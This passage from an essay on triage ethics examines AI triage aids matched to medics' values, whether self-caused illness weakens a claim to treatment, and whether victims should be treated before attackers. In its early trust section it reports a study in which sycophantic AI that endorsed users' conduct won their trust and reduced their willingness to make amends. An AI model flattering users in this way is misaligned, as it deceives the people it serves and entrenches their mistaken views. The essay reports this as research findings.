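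Hiding the AI keeps people's feelings about machines out of their ratings. Cohn and colleagues also hid it. But a medic using a real triage aid would know it was an AI, and that could change her answer in either direction. Smith and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people preferred to delegate to an AI.

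### Agreement, trust and correctness

An aid agrees with a medic if it picks the patient she would have picked. She trusts it if she is willing to let it choose. The choice is correct if that patient ought to go first. Even in simple medical cases, an aid can meet some of these conditions and not others. A medic who misreads a wound will agree with an aid that misreads it in the same way, and may trust it more as a result.

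Researchers can measure the gap between trust and correctness when they know the right answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counted 49 cases in which physicians relied most on an AI that gave the wrong answer, and five in which they gave a lower rank to an AI that gave the right one. The In the Moment experiments had no answer key for whether patients deserve care, so they could not include a similar count.

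Agreement can also raise trust when the user is in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom human readers had judged to be at fault. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. In both, participants put more trust in an AI that endorsed their behaviour than in one that did not, and rated its answers higher. The endorsement also made them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. A matched triage aid applies the medic's values to other people, so it doesn't flatter her in this way. But it might make her more certain of a view about attackers that she would otherwise have questioned, and none of the triage experiments tested for that.

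*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) comes closest to separating better decisions from greater trust. In a simulated military search, 54 people looked for gunmen in a town. A robot advised them whether to send in an armoured machine first, which protected them but took time, so good advice depended on how they valued safety against speed. In one experiment, the robot started with no information about people's usual priorities. Adopting each user's priorities then raised trust and made users think the team was performing better, but its measured performance stayed the same. In the other experiment, the robot started from priorities typical of earlier users, and matching it to the individual brought no clear benefit even in trust. A sensible default may therefore produce much of the trust that a personal setting would.

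If agreement produces trust, it should do so whether the shared values are good or bad. A medic with a strong affiliation focus, who would treat a lightly wounded comrade before a dying stranger, might well prefer an aid that did the same, and McVay and colleagues would have counted her preference as a success. Cohn and colleagues warn that an aid matched to someone who cares strongly about quality of life could give severely disabled patients lower priority, and they want professional standards to limit how far personal settings can go.

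DARPA took its definition of trust from research on organisations, where it means one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". A medic who delegates to an aid may risk her career and her conscience, but the patient, who may die, is more vulnerable. In the experiments, researchers asked people who delegate whether they would accept the aid's decisions, but did not ask patients whether they would accept an aid set to a stranger's view of what they deserve.

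DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) sets a more demanding goal than a high trust rating, which is technology that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". A medic could be wise to trust an aid that doesn't share all her values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* analyses this choice formally and concludes that a user must weigh any mismatch in values against the system's accuracy and what it can do that she cannot. Handing over every kind of problem would require a near-perfect match, but handing over a specific task can make sense despite a large mismatch.

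Suppose a medic has to rank 100 pairs of patients. Four pairs consist of a victim and a more badly injured attacker, and she believes that the victim should go first. These numbers are invented:

| | Ordinary pairs ranked correctly (of 96) | Attacker and victim pairs ranked as she wants (of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medic alone | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| An aid that ignores desert | 92 | 0 | 92 |

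By her own standards, she should use the aid, unless each of the four special pairs matters to her more than twice as much as an ordinary one. If she refuses because it disagrees with her about attackers, eight other pairs of patients lose the benefit of the aid. That loss could also be a reason to offer a desert setting, if she wouldn't use the aid without one. To find out, researchers would have to compare a matched aid with an equally accurate fixed one and record what happened to the patients.

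### Does disagreement mean there is no right answer?

The programme's researchers can reply that correctness is the wrong test for these cases. DARPA defines a difficult domain as one where trusted decision-makers disagree and "no right answer exists". If no right answer exists about whether a patient deserves care, a matched aid cannot be wrong about it, and the user's trust may be the best measure available. Hu and colleagues write more cautiously that there "may not be a single right answer".

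But disagreement among experts doesn't show that all their answers are acceptable. If half the doctors in a hospital favoured patients of their own religion, that would not make religion a good reason to treat someone first. Someone would have to show separately that both sides had acceptable reasons.

Chandak and colleagues made such a check before treating disagreement about a dilemma as legitimate. One physician reviewed each dilemma, then a second did so without knowing the first one's verdict. The reviewers looked for cases in which both options were medically plausible and rejected 60 of the 110 candidates. DARPA's safeguard was to copy people whom the military already trusts with critical decisions. That trust is some evidence of their skill, but a surgeon can earn it over a whole career without being asked whether robbers should wait for care.

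Disagreement about desert is also unlike most disagreements the programme studies. A cautious medic and a bold one both want patients to survive, but they differ over how much risk to take. Two medics who disagree about desert may differ over whether it should affect triage at all. One thinks her colleague is ignoring the victim's stronger claim to care, and her colleague thinks she is punishing a patient. Medical training doesn't make either of them an expert on that question.

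In the *ALIGN* demonstration, the thief has the more serious injuries, so a medic who goes by severity treats him first. The case is hard only for someone who already thinks merit can compete with severity, so it is not evidence that merit may count. The ambulance case from the earlier experiment suits the researchers' argument better, because the robber and the shop clerk are equally badly hurt and a medic cannot choose between them by severity. Even there, a medic who thinks merit should not count could leave with the patient already on board, or toss a coin, without judging either man.

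Defenders of the setting can rightly answer that no option is neutral, since an aid that ignores patients' conduct would impose its developers' contested view on a medic who believes that victims have the stronger claim. But an adjustable aid also imposes a view, chosen by the medic instead of the developer, on a patient who chose neither of them and has to live with the result. Whether the medic may make that choice depends partly on whether patients' past conduct is ever a good reason to treat them later, and counting the experts who think so cannot settle that.

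## Should people who caused their own illness have a weaker claim to treatment?

Self-caused illness is the most debated case of responsibility in medicine. It differs from the case of the robber and the shop clerk because the patient may have wronged nobody. If a man who smoked for thirty years should wait behind a woman whose illness was bad luck, the reason must be that treating him first would be unfair to her.

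### The argument from fairness

The usual argument for a weaker claim comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck but can be just when they result from people's own choices. It relies on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between two kinds of luck, which the economist John Roemer explained in Boston Review in 1995. If a truck runs a red light and hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing, she has had bad "brute luck", because she could have done nothing to avoid it. If the truck hits her while she is jaywalking, she has had bad "option luck", because she took a gamble and lost. Luck egalitarians think society should make up for bad brute luck, but not necessarily for bad option luck.

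Suppose two patients need a heart transplant and have the same prospects, but only one could have stayed well by living differently. If he gets the only heart, the other patient suffers for his choices. Shlomi Segall, a political philosopher who has written a book applying luck egalitarianism to health, thinks it also matters whether society could reasonably have expected the patient to avoid the illness. That condition would protect a doctor who catches Ebola while volunteering in an outbreak, because although she knowingly took the risk, nobody could reasonably have expected her to stay at home.

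As with liability, the argument doesn't depend on wanting the patient to suffer, and it no longer applies if a second heart becomes available. Davies, De Marco and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsibility and Healthcare*, a collection of essays by philosophers and psychologists, that they know of nobody who thinks people should suffer poor health for their habits even when helping them would cost nothing.

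Some people also hope that a strict rule would discourage others from smoking or drinking. Jeanette Kennett, a philosopher who contributed to the collection, finds no hard evidence that the prospect of losing treatment changes anyone's habits. Even if it did, the patient who lost his place would suffer for other people's benefit.

### Drinkers and livers

Moss and Siegler (1991), in *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, made the best-known case for acting on such a principle. The US agency that ran Medicare had recommended paying for liver transplants for abstinent patients with alcoholic cirrhosis, on the same terms as for everyone else. Moss and Siegler objected that there were far too few livers. In 1985, liver disease killed 63,737 Americans, at least 36,000 of them through alcohol, and surgeons performed fewer than 1,000 liver transplants. They proposed putting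 patients with alcohol-related liver failure lower on the list, without excluding them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Livers are absolutely scarce. A patient with kidney failure can live on dialysis, but a patient with liver failure who doesn't get a transplant dies.
2. Alcoholism is a disease, and people are not to blame for having it.
3. Treatment for alcoholism works for many people, and liver failure usually takes 10 to 20 years of heavy drinking to develop, so there is time to get help.
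4. Someone who doesn't get help is therefore responsible for the liver failure, though not for the alcoholism. Moss and Siegler compare him to a person with type 1 diabetes, who didn't choose the disease but has to take insulin.
5. When some patients must die, it is fair to prefer those who had no chance to prevent their illness.

They would rather give a first working liver to a child born with blocked bile ducts than a second one to a man born with a healthy liver. They also feared the public would stop supporting transplantation if drinkers received more than half of the livers, though they accepted that majority opinion could be wrong.

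The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. Moss and Siegler cite a review in which more than two thirds of patients who accepted therapy improved, and a study of doctors with alcohol problems who were all abstinent nearly three years, on average, after starting treatment. But doctors have careers to lose and know where to find help, so their success is weak evidence of how an unemployed labourer would do. In the review, up to a third of the patients who tried treatment didn't improve. A rule that rewards effort shouldn't penalise them, yet under the proposal, the alcoholics with the best chance of a transplant were those who had never been offered treatment and had since stopped drinking. Patients who had been through treatment and stopped drinking would mostly have to hope for a spare liver in a region with more donors.

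Moss and Siegler blame the drinker for neglecting his own treatment. Another argument concerns how his drinking affects other patients. If hospitals use every suitable liver, each recipient takes one from someone else on the list, so people might have a duty not to add to the competition. Brudney (2007), in *Are Alcoholics Less Deserving of Liver Transplants?*, holds that drinking weakens a claim only when it becomes "a callous indifference to others' needs", which requires knowing the consequences of heavy drinking. That condition is hard to meet, because a man can drink for twenty years without thinking about the transplant list, and he may be careless rather than callous.

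The philosopher Walter Glannon argued in 1998 that alcoholics may have enough control over how their condition develops to weaken their claim to a liver. He returned to Moss and Siegler's proposal in *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009). *Justice and liability in organ allocation* also concludes that drinkers are, in general, liable to lower priority, but it concedes that singling them out may seem unfair. Anyone who needs a transplant because of avoidable conduct adds to the competition for organs in the same way.

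### Comparing two smokers

All these arguments require some way to tell how responsible a patient is. Roemer proposed one in 1993. A society lists the circumstances that affect a habit and that it considers beyond a person's control, such as age, sex, ethnicity and occupation. It groups people who share the same circumstances and treats differences in behaviour within each group as choice. It compares people from different groups by their rank within their own group.

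In Roemer's example from Boston Review, half of 60-year-old white female professors have smoked for less than 8 years, and half of black male steelworkers of the same age have smoked for less than 30. Roemer therefore counts a professor who smoked for 8 years and a steelworker who smoked for 30 as equally responsible, because each is at the median for their group and neither is responsible for belonging to it. Under this method, a patient who smoked for longer can also be less responsible than one who smoked for fewer years. The example below uses Roemer's medians and two invented patients.

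| | Professor | Steelworker |
|---|---|---|
| Median years smoked in the group | 8 | 30 |
| Years this patient smoked | 20 | 25 |
| Share of the group who smoked for less time | 80% | 40% |

The professor smoked for five years less, but she counts as more responsible because she smoked for longer than most people in her position.

Roemer devised this to decide how much of a patient's lung cancer treatment the public should pay for, not whom to treat first. In fact, Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, gives two reasons why a health service might treat everyone with the same disease and severity alike. Otherwise doctors would have to pry into patients' lives, and patients might trust them less. A triage aid that ranked people by his method would need:

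- a list of circumstances, approved by someone with the authority to decide what people can't help;
- the patient's details for each one, including sensitive facts such as ethnicity or parents' income;
- an accurate history of the habit, in years and amounts;
- the range of histories in the patient's group, from a survey large enough to make the percentages reliable;
- evidence that the habit caused this illness in this patient;
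- a rule for how much responsibility should count against urgency and prognosis.

The survey alone would be a lot of work. Roemer's example has five circumstances, three with two possible values and two with four, which makes 128 groups. In a population of about a million, that leaves an average of roughly 8,000 people in each. Sweden's national registry allows more than a thousand groups, but no developing country has the data for a fine division.

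Any circumstance missing from the list counts as choice. Roemer's example is an inborn susceptibility to nicotine. Suppose the professor has it, and only 30% of professors who share it smoked for less than 20 years. Her score then falls from 80% to 30%, below the steelworker's 40%, and he becomes the more responsible of the two. The order reverses because she is compared with a different group, even though neither of them has behaved differently.

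Nir Eyal, a bioethicist writing in the collection by Davies and colleagues, describes one case where the method is too lenient and another where it is too harsh. In the first, a factory director opens a smoking club for male workers, and those who join are almost sure of a very well-paid promotion. All the men in the group take up smoking, so the method treats none of them as responsible, although each made an informed choice to risk his health for money. In the second, one person in a hundred carries a gene that makes smoking irresistible, and carriers are spread evenly across all groups. The method treats a professor with the gene as unusually responsible for her smoking, because few professors smoke for as long as she does.

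Roemer thinks philosophers who build such examples hold social science to an impossible standard, since planners need only get things approximately right. That is a good answer for setting a lung cancer budget, where mistakes about individuals can cancel out. But if triage software puts a patient in the wrong group and she dies as a result, mistakes in other patients' favor don't make up for her death.

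### Harshness and luck

A motorcyclist without a helmet crashes and lies badly injured beside the road. If he is responsible for his injuries, a strict luck egalitarian seems to have no reason to send an ambulance. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raised this objection in 1999. As Elizabeth Shaw explains in the Davies and colleagues collection, Anderson thought luck egalitarianism contradicted itself because it is based on equal concern for everyone, yet it allows people to end up in misery because of a single gamble.

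Segall and others reply that when two patients need the same heart, one will go without whatever the rule, and a coin toss would be just as harsh to the loser. This reply works when two patients compete directly for something that cannot be shared, but it doesn't justify leaving the motorcyclist at the roadside when an ambulance is free. The harshness objection therefore rules out refusing people treatment, but leaves open whether responsibility may affect who is treated first.

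Cappelen and Norheim (2005), in *Responsibility in health care*, raise a difficulty within luck egalitarianism. Two people smoke the same amount for the same number of years, and only one gets cancer. A rule that lowers smokers' priority affects only the one who fell ill, although the difference between them is luck. Cappelen and Norheim conclude that people should be held responsible for their choices, not for how those choices turn out, so a sickbed or the scene of an accident is the wrong place to do it.

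If smokers get lower priority for hospital beds, one smoker may die while another with the same habit stays healthy and loses nothing. A defender of lower priority can say that the healthy smoker isn't competing for a bed, and that among the people who are, one took an avoidable risk and another did not. That explains why the rule compares patients only with other patients, but it doesn't justify such different outcomes for the two smokers.

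### Could the patient have done otherwise?

*Blaming the Patient* argues that doctors should not use past drinking to lower a patient's priority, or even to break a tie, because people who argue from responsibility overestimate how much people with alcohol problems know and control. Moss and Siegler partly answer this by holding patients responsible for seeking treatment rather than for the drinking itself, since someone who can't refuse a drink may still be able to call a clinic.

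But it is hard to establish whether he could. Kennett points out that a fair assessment, sometimes made decades after the habit began, would have to rule out poverty, trauma, abuse, untreated mental illness and early exposure to drugs. She doubts that medical staff have the expertise to do this.

There is also a dispute about which choices count as free enough. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who co-edited the Davies and colleagues collection, thinks much depends on whether the risk was unreasonable. On his view, a smoker who turns down a proper chance to quit is responsible, but a doctor who volunteers in an Ebola outbreak is not. Eyal argues nearly the opposite. He thinks people who do something pointlessly bad for themselves have the strongest claim to be excused, because it probably reveals a weakness in their willpower or decision-making that isn't their fault. Anyone writing a responsibility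 score for a triage aid would have to choose between these views, since smoking could count against a patient on Savulescu's view and in the patient's favour on Eyal's.

Social causes make the problem harder. Kennett quotes Linda Tirado, who wrote in 2013 about smoking while poor. Tirado was always exhausted, and when she was too tired to take another step, a cigarette let her keep going for an hour. Kennett thinks poor people can still choose, but she argues that their options are often so limited that it would be unfair to blame them for taking a bad one.

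Luck egalitarians can reply that their view already allows for this, because they can adjust for circumstances, as Roemer does. Some go further and say that nobody should be held to their choices until everyone has had equal opportunities. That answers the objection, but no existing health system meets the condition, so the principle would not apply anywhere today. Savulescu and Ben Davies require only that people have had sufficient opportunity. Moss and Siegler also allowed for poverty. They thought a poor alcoholic had a stronger claim to a liver than a rich one, because many treatment programmes were closed to people without money or insurance.

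The most general objection is that nobody is ever responsible for a choice in the way that would justify making them suffer for it. If our genes and surroundings fix everything we decide, we couldn't have decided otherwise, and if our decisions are partly random, we don't control the randomness. Shaw thinks serious doubt about responsibility is enough for the objection to succeed, because we should have very strong grounds for believing that someone deserves a grave harm before we impose it for that reason. Philosophers have argued about free will for thousands of years without settling it. She also doubts that damaging one's own health is morally wrong, or that a serious loss of treatment could be a proportionate response.

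Roemer takes the more common view among philosophers, compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible even if everything they do has a physical cause. He generally holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought. Triage also differs from a criminal trial, where a court with doubts can acquit the defendant and nobody goes to prison in his place. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients cannot give both the benefit of the doubt, but she can take the first to arrive or toss a coin, and neither method requires her to believe anything about how they lived. Shaw's doubt therefore still gives her a reason to leave responsibility out of the decision.

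### What the doctor would have to find out

Neil Levy, another of the editors, grants for the sake of argument that people are often responsible for their habits. He argues that we can still rarely judge a particular patient's responsibility well enough to use it even as a tiebreaker. Part of the problem is that the habit may not have caused the illness, since people who have never smoked also get heart disease. Moss and Siegler explained that they singled out livers because doctors can seldom trace a failing heart to one habit, whereas the link between alcohol and alcoholic liver disease is much clearer. So the objection is weaker for some diseases, but a general-purpose triage aid would have to deal with all of them.

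A patient usually knows more about his drinking than anyone else. If he could lose his place by telling the truth, he has a reason to lie, but his doctor needs the truth to treat him safely. Kennett cites an Australian report in which 60% of 300 people who injected drugs said hospital staff had treated them badly. The report linked such experiences to people avoiding health care afterwards. Those patients faced hostile staff rather than an official rule about responsibility, so the findings only suggest what such a rule might do.

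The best reply to the worry that patients won't speak freely to their own doctors is to have an independent panel assess responsibility, as a court assesses guilt. But much of the panel's evidence about patients' habits would come from notes their doctors wrote after asking them.

### Is lower priority a punishment?

Kennett argues that denying someone treatment because of past behaviour is punishment, whatever doctors call it. It is harsh, unwelcome and imposed without the patient's say, and it usually expresses disapproval. Before punishing anyone, a court must establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, allow the accused an advocate, and choose a sentence in proportion to the offence. Hospitals have no comparable procedure, and it isn't clear how much untreated pain, for example, would be proportionate to twenty years of smoking.

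She also thinks moral disapproval already affects which patients get good care. People disapprove less of a stressed executive with heart disease than of a smoker with the same condition, and hospitals don't turn away people who injure themselves in expensive sports. One man with a history of drug use said he got nothing stronger than paracetamol after a motorbike accident left a bone sticking out through his skin. Kennett considers whether a health service could make such judgements impartial by delegating them to an AI program, but says these programs tend to reproduce the discrimination in the patterns they learn from.

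Supporters of lower priority can answer part of this, since they would gladly treat the drinker if there were enough livers. The man with the broken leg is not a counterexample, because strong painkillers aren't normally scarce and giving him some would not have deprived anyone else. This answer is a weaker defence of the rule in practice, because a clinician who applies a principle of fairness will put the same patient last as one who dislikes drinkers. A hospital that allowed the rule would therefore find it hard to detect clinicians acting on dislike.

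A related complaint is that lower priority penalises people twice, since a drinker whose liver has failed also moves down the transplant list. But a woman whose liver failed by chance has suffered the same loss, so his illness can't make up for anything he owes her. The complaint is stronger when a smoker has paid tobacco tax for decades. If the tax covers the extra cost of treating smokers, he has already paid for his choice, and a longer wait would penalise him again.

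### Taxes, tie-breakers and second chances

Cappelen and Norheim would use the tax instead of giving patients lower priority. They suggest setting it so that the revenue equals the extra cost of treating illness caused by smoking. If that cost were £10 million a year and smokers bought 5 million packets, the tax would be £2 a packet. Every smoker would pay the same rate, whether or not they became ill, and everyone would get the same treatment. This avoids abandoning the motorcyclist, treating smokers differently because of luck in who gets cancer, and making doctors act as investigators.

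The tax would also fall on a new father who buys one cigar, and it couldn't reach people whose unhealthy habit is inactivity. Davies and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with unhealthy lifestyles may cost health services less over their lifetimes, in which case there would be no extra cost to recover. The larger problem for triage is that a tax can't increase the supply of livers for transplant. It can pay for more beds and nurses before an emergency, but it doesn't help decide which of two patients should get a bed they both need now.

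Another compromise is to consider responsibility only when two patients are otherwise equal. This avoids passing over a sicker patient to reward a more careful one, but how well it does so depends on what counts as equal. Suppose a hospital treats two patients as tied when their expected benefits differ by less than half a year. If a drinker would gain 4.4 years from a liver transplant and another patient would gain 4.0, the hospital would give the liver to the other patient because of the drinking, losing 0.4 expected years of life. A wider margin for ties would give responsibility more weight, even though it would formally remain a tie-breaker.

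Segall has considered a weighted lottery, in which a patient responsible for his illness keeps some chance of treatment. With odds of 60 to 40, for example, wrongly judging a patient responsible would reduce his chance from 50% to 40%, rather than to zero. That is an advantage if judgements about responsibility are as unreliable as Levy believes, but the patient's chances would still depend on such a judgement.

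Savulescu proposes holding people responsible only after they have had a fair opportunity to change. A doctor tells a smoker what his habit is likely to do, explains how the health service may respond, and offers real help with quitting. In some versions, switching to vaping counts as success. His smoking counts against him later only if he fails to change. This meets several objections better than the other compromises do. The smoker knows what is at stake and has had help, and the service has a record of the offer, so nobody has to investigate his upbringing to judge whether he is responsible. Moss and Siegler similarly made an exception for alcoholics who had never been offered treatment.

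Offering smokers help to quit doesn't remove the problem of control, because a heavily addicted smoker may accept the help and still fail. The rule would also be unfair if offers reached some people more easily than others. A patient with a regular doctor might have three documented chances to quit, while a homeless patient had none. The homeless patient would then keep his full priority, which seems right, but the rule would give people a reason to avoid doctors who might offer help.

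### When minutes and facts are short

Most of the arguments for counting responsibility against patients were not meant for emergencies. Moss and Siegler said alcoholics should receive their fair share of blood, surgery and intensive care beds, because those resources are only relatively scarce. Roemer was writing about who pays for care. Savulescu's proposal depends on an offer made months or years before treatment.

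A motorcyclist without a helmet on and a car passenger may arrive from the same crash, equally badly hurt, when only one operating theatre is free. Staff could be wrong to blame the motorcyclist for his injuries, even if his responsibility looks obvious. The ambulance crew could have removed his helmet at the scene, and if his worst injury is a ruptured spleen, a helmet would have made no difference. Someone could find out by questioning witnesses and reviewing the scans, but that would delay surgery while both patients were bleeding.

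Because triage is fast, judgements of responsibility would also depend on which habits staff can notice quickly. Staff can smell alcohol and see needle marks within seconds, but they can't see thirty years of overwork or a habit of skipping blood pressure tablets. An emergency rule about responsibility would therefore fall on patients with visible habits, who are often the people Kennett describes as already getting worse care.

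The case for counting responsibility in an emergency is strongest in a pandemic when ventilators become as scarce as livers and some of the patients have refused a free vaccine. The offer was recent and recorded, and refusing it made severe illness more likely. Kennett accepts that some opponents of vaccination may be culpable for their illness, but she doesn't think medical staff should decide which. Even then, the record wouldn't show whether a patient didn't care about others or had believed a frightening story from someone she trusted.

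In ordinary emergencies, the fairness argument may still be sound in principle, but staff rarely have the facts to apply it. They can also use methods that don't require those facts, such as treating equally ill patients in order of arrival. The objections about knowledge and trust are strongest in these emergencies, while the harshness objection is weaker than it first appears because it doesn't apply to a true tie.

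Software would only partly change this. A triage aid linked to medical records could search twenty years of notes in seconds, so time would limit it less than it limits a nurse. But it would still depend on what patients had chosen to tell their doctors. If two men had drunk equally heavily for equally long, and only one had admitted it to his doctor, the aid would give the man who admitted it lower priority.

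## Should victims be treated before their attackers?

An attacker and his victim may need the same surgeon at the same moment. Researchers who measure merit focus ask medics which of the two to treat first. Blame probably has its strongest claim to affect triage in this case, because the attacker has hurt someone else, whereas a heavy drinker who needs a liver may have hurt only himself. But the usual professional rule is medical neutrality, under which medics rank patients by their medical condition, whoever they are and whatever they have done.

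### What the laws of war require

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 has the plainest version of the rule: "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article binds whichever side holds the wounded, in wars between states and in occupied territory. It protects soldiers, members of militias that carry arms openly and obey the laws of war, and some civilians who travel with an army, such as war correspondents. A British medic who reaches a wounded enemy soldier and the comrade of hers he shot must therefore decide whom to treat first by the urgency of their wounds. If her triage aid were set to give merit a high weight and ranked her comrade first despite his lighter injuries, she could not lawfully follow it.

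A man who stabs people at a bus stop doesn't belong to any of these groups, and neither do his victims. *Attitudes of nurses, paramedics, and medics towards security prisoners* notes that the Convention has guidance on enemy fighters and prisoners of war but no similar guidance on terrorists. Article 3 of the Convention, which covers civil wars, requires both sides to collect and care for the wounded but sets no order of treatment.

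A later treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), fills part of the gap. It protects wounded civilians as well as soldiers, provided they refrain from hostile acts, and Article 10 forbids any distinction among them on "any grounds other than medical ones". Read literally, that rules out using blame even to break ties. But the Protocol covers only international conflicts and binds only the states that joined it. Israel has not joined, and the United States signed it but has not ratified it. A second protocol has the same rule for civil wars and, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, protects the wounded whether or not they took part in the fighting. The Red Cross also lists the rule as customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed, as the guide explains in *Wounded and sick persons*.

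None of this law applies to an ordinary robbery, but the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, has guidance for doctors that covers other violence as well as war. The *WMA Statement in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Situations of Violence* (2023) states that physicians' primary obligation is to their patients. An earlier version, the *WMA Regulations in Times of Armed Conflict and Other Situations of Violence* (2012), stated that medical ethics is the same in war and peace. These are professional standards, not laws, and they address physicians, although a paramedic or a volunteer with a first-aid bag often reaches the attacker first.

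Neutral triage doesn't always put the worst injured first, as a responder to several attacks in Jerusalem told The Algemeiner in *Treating Terrorists Before Victims* (2015). An attacker with little chance of survival might wait for purely medical reasons. According to *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, military rules for mass casualties can put soldiers who could return to battle ahead of more critically wounded patients, including compatriots. This is hard to reconcile with Article 12, but it ranks patients by their usefulness, which gives no support to ranking them by blame.

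### Israel's "charity begins at home" clause

In 2008 the Israeli Medical Association made an exception for victims of terrorist attacks, which it later withdrew. The exception was a clause in a paper it published that year. According to +972 Magazine's *Violence sparks medical ethics fight in Israel*, the clause allowed medical staff to treat victims first, on the principle that "charity begins at home". JTA's *New Israeli ethics guidelines call for treating terrorist first in some cases* says it instructed staff to do so, even if the attacker was more severely injured. Bergman's *Liberalism Run Amok*, a hostile account of the later change, also calls the clause an instruction, for cases where staff or equipment were short.

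The clause became a public issue in the autumn of 2015, during a wave of stabbings and car-rammings. Eli Bin, who ran the national ambulance service Magen David Adom, argued on the radio with Yehuda Meshi Zahav, the chairman of ZAKA, an emergency volunteer organisation. Bin said his crews treated the most seriously wounded person first. Meshi Zahav thought attackers should get no help. Hadas Ziv of Physicians for Human Rights Israel then found the clause in the rules and complained to the Association that it violated medical neutrality. The Association's ethics board met on 1 December, and most members agreed to delete the clause. Priority was then to depend only on the severity of a patient's wounds and the chance of survival.

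Critics of this decision wanted different things. Asa Kasher, the philosopher who wrote the Israeli army's code of conduct, imagined an attacker whose wounds were "slightly more serious" than his victim's, and asked what anyone could tell the victim's family if she died waiting. Yuval Cherlow, a rabbi who sat on the Health Ministry's ethics committee, wanted victims to go first in every attack, unless medics couldn't easily tell victims from attackers. ZAKA announced that its volunteers would keep treating victims first, however badly the attacker was hurt. Kasher's example supports an exception for near ties, but the clause, as JTA and Bergman describe it, was much broader.

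Bergman also quotes Meshi Zahav as saying that volunteers would first treat the "injured Jewish victim". That is a preference for a group, and so is "charity begins at home". Suppose a Jewish extremist stabs a Palestinian and a guard then shoots the attacker. Medics following a rule about culpability would treat the Palestinian first, but medics following a rule about looking after their own might start with the attacker. In the terms used in the triage experiments, the 2008 clause's name reflects affiliation focus, although its supporters mostly defended it with arguments about merit.

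The Israeli case also offers little evidence of how a victims-first rule works in practice. Magen David Adom, the country's main ambulance service, told JTA that it had always prioritised patients by severity alone. Leonid Eidelman, the Association's head, said that Israeli medics had always been neutral and that the Association removed the clause once it realised the wording could contradict this. If they were right, the ambulance service ignored the exception for seven years.

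### After October 2023

The dispute returned in a harsher form after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Some of the attackers were also wounded. In *Wartime Homefront Medical Ethics*, Kamin-Friedman, Peled Raz and Karako-Eyal describe how a rumour that Sheba Medical Center was treating attackers brought hundreds of rioters to the hospital. Under public pressure, the health minister told public hospitals not to treat suspected terrorists, and some hospitals refused to treat them. On 19 December the ministry issued formal guidelines that sent suspects to a field hospital with military staff, but allowed transfers to civilian hospitals if a patient's life was in danger or a doctor expected an irreversible disability.

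Kamin-Friedman and her co-authors, who work in health policy, bioethics and law, judge that the refusals violated beneficence, the duty to act for a patient's good. The refusals also went further than a victims-first rule requires, because turning an attacker away when a bed is free doesn't get a victim treated sooner. Separate hospitals can spare victims the sight of their attackers, but they create other problems. The Israeli Medical Association raised allegations of unethical treatment of prisoners at Sde Teiman, a site with a separate field hospital, and its ethics chairman had only limited access to the site.

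The Israeli Medical Association opposed the refusals. Its *Humanitarianism and Public Health* records that it stated in January 2024 that doctors would treat Gazan civilians and attackers "according to medical necessity only", and that in April it wrote to hospital directors to reaffirm the duty to treat everyone without discrimination. In August 2025 its ethics board reaffirmed a 2003 position paper on medical care during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and announced plans to update it. The published summary does not mention the order of treatment or restore the 2008 clause.

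### Has the attacker lost his claim?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives the most careful argument for putting the victim first, in *Justice and liability in organ allocation*. He starts with self-defence. If a man runs at a woman with a meat cleaver, she may kill him if she has no other way to stop him. Most people would allow this even if someone had forced him to attack by threatening him with torture, so he can be liable to defensive killing without being culpable. But if a villain had drugged him and he had no control over his body, he would be no more liable than a bystander. McMahan concludes that people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat.

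He then applies this to a harm that has already happened. A reckless driver at the top of the waiting list for a liver hits a pedestrian and destroys her liver. One liver arrives that fits only these two, and they need it equally. McMahan thinks giving it to the driver would be unjust. Before the crash, a third party could rightly have killed the driver if that was the only way to save her, so afterwards it must also be right to let him die to save her from the same act. The argument is based on liability, not desert, so the driver would keep his claim if the liver didn't fit the pedestrian. But because he created a situation in which one of them must die, he should be the one to die.

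This reasoning applies better to an attacker whom the police have shot than to the driver. The attacker meant to hurt his victim, and he is usually also responsible for his own wounds, because the police shot him to stop the attack. Both patients therefore need the same surgeon because of what he did.

McMahan's liability argument can also favour a bad man over a good one. He compares a murderer, who caught hepatitis from a blood transfusion as a child, with a thoroughly nice man who ruined his liver by driving recklessly once. The argument favours the murderer because he is not responsible for needing a liver. McMahan admits that his intuition, all things considered, is to save the nice man. A triage aid that scored patients on their general moral merit would not be applying his argument.

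The argument is weakest where it moves from what may be done to a wrongdoer before the harm to what may be done afterward. McMahan describes a healthy driver who destroys a pedestrian's liver, when his own liver is the only one that could save her. If she could permissibly have killed him to prevent the crash, it is hard to explain why surgeons can't take his liver now. Doing so would legally be murder, and most people would probably agree that it is. McMahan doesn't think a right to bodily integrity explains the difference, since blowing up the driver in his car would violate his body far more. He leaves the puzzle unsolved because his main argument concerns only whom to save. But the case suggests that a wrongdoer regains some protection once the wrong is over, and a defender of neutrality could count equal access to a doctor as part of that protection.

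### An exception for terror

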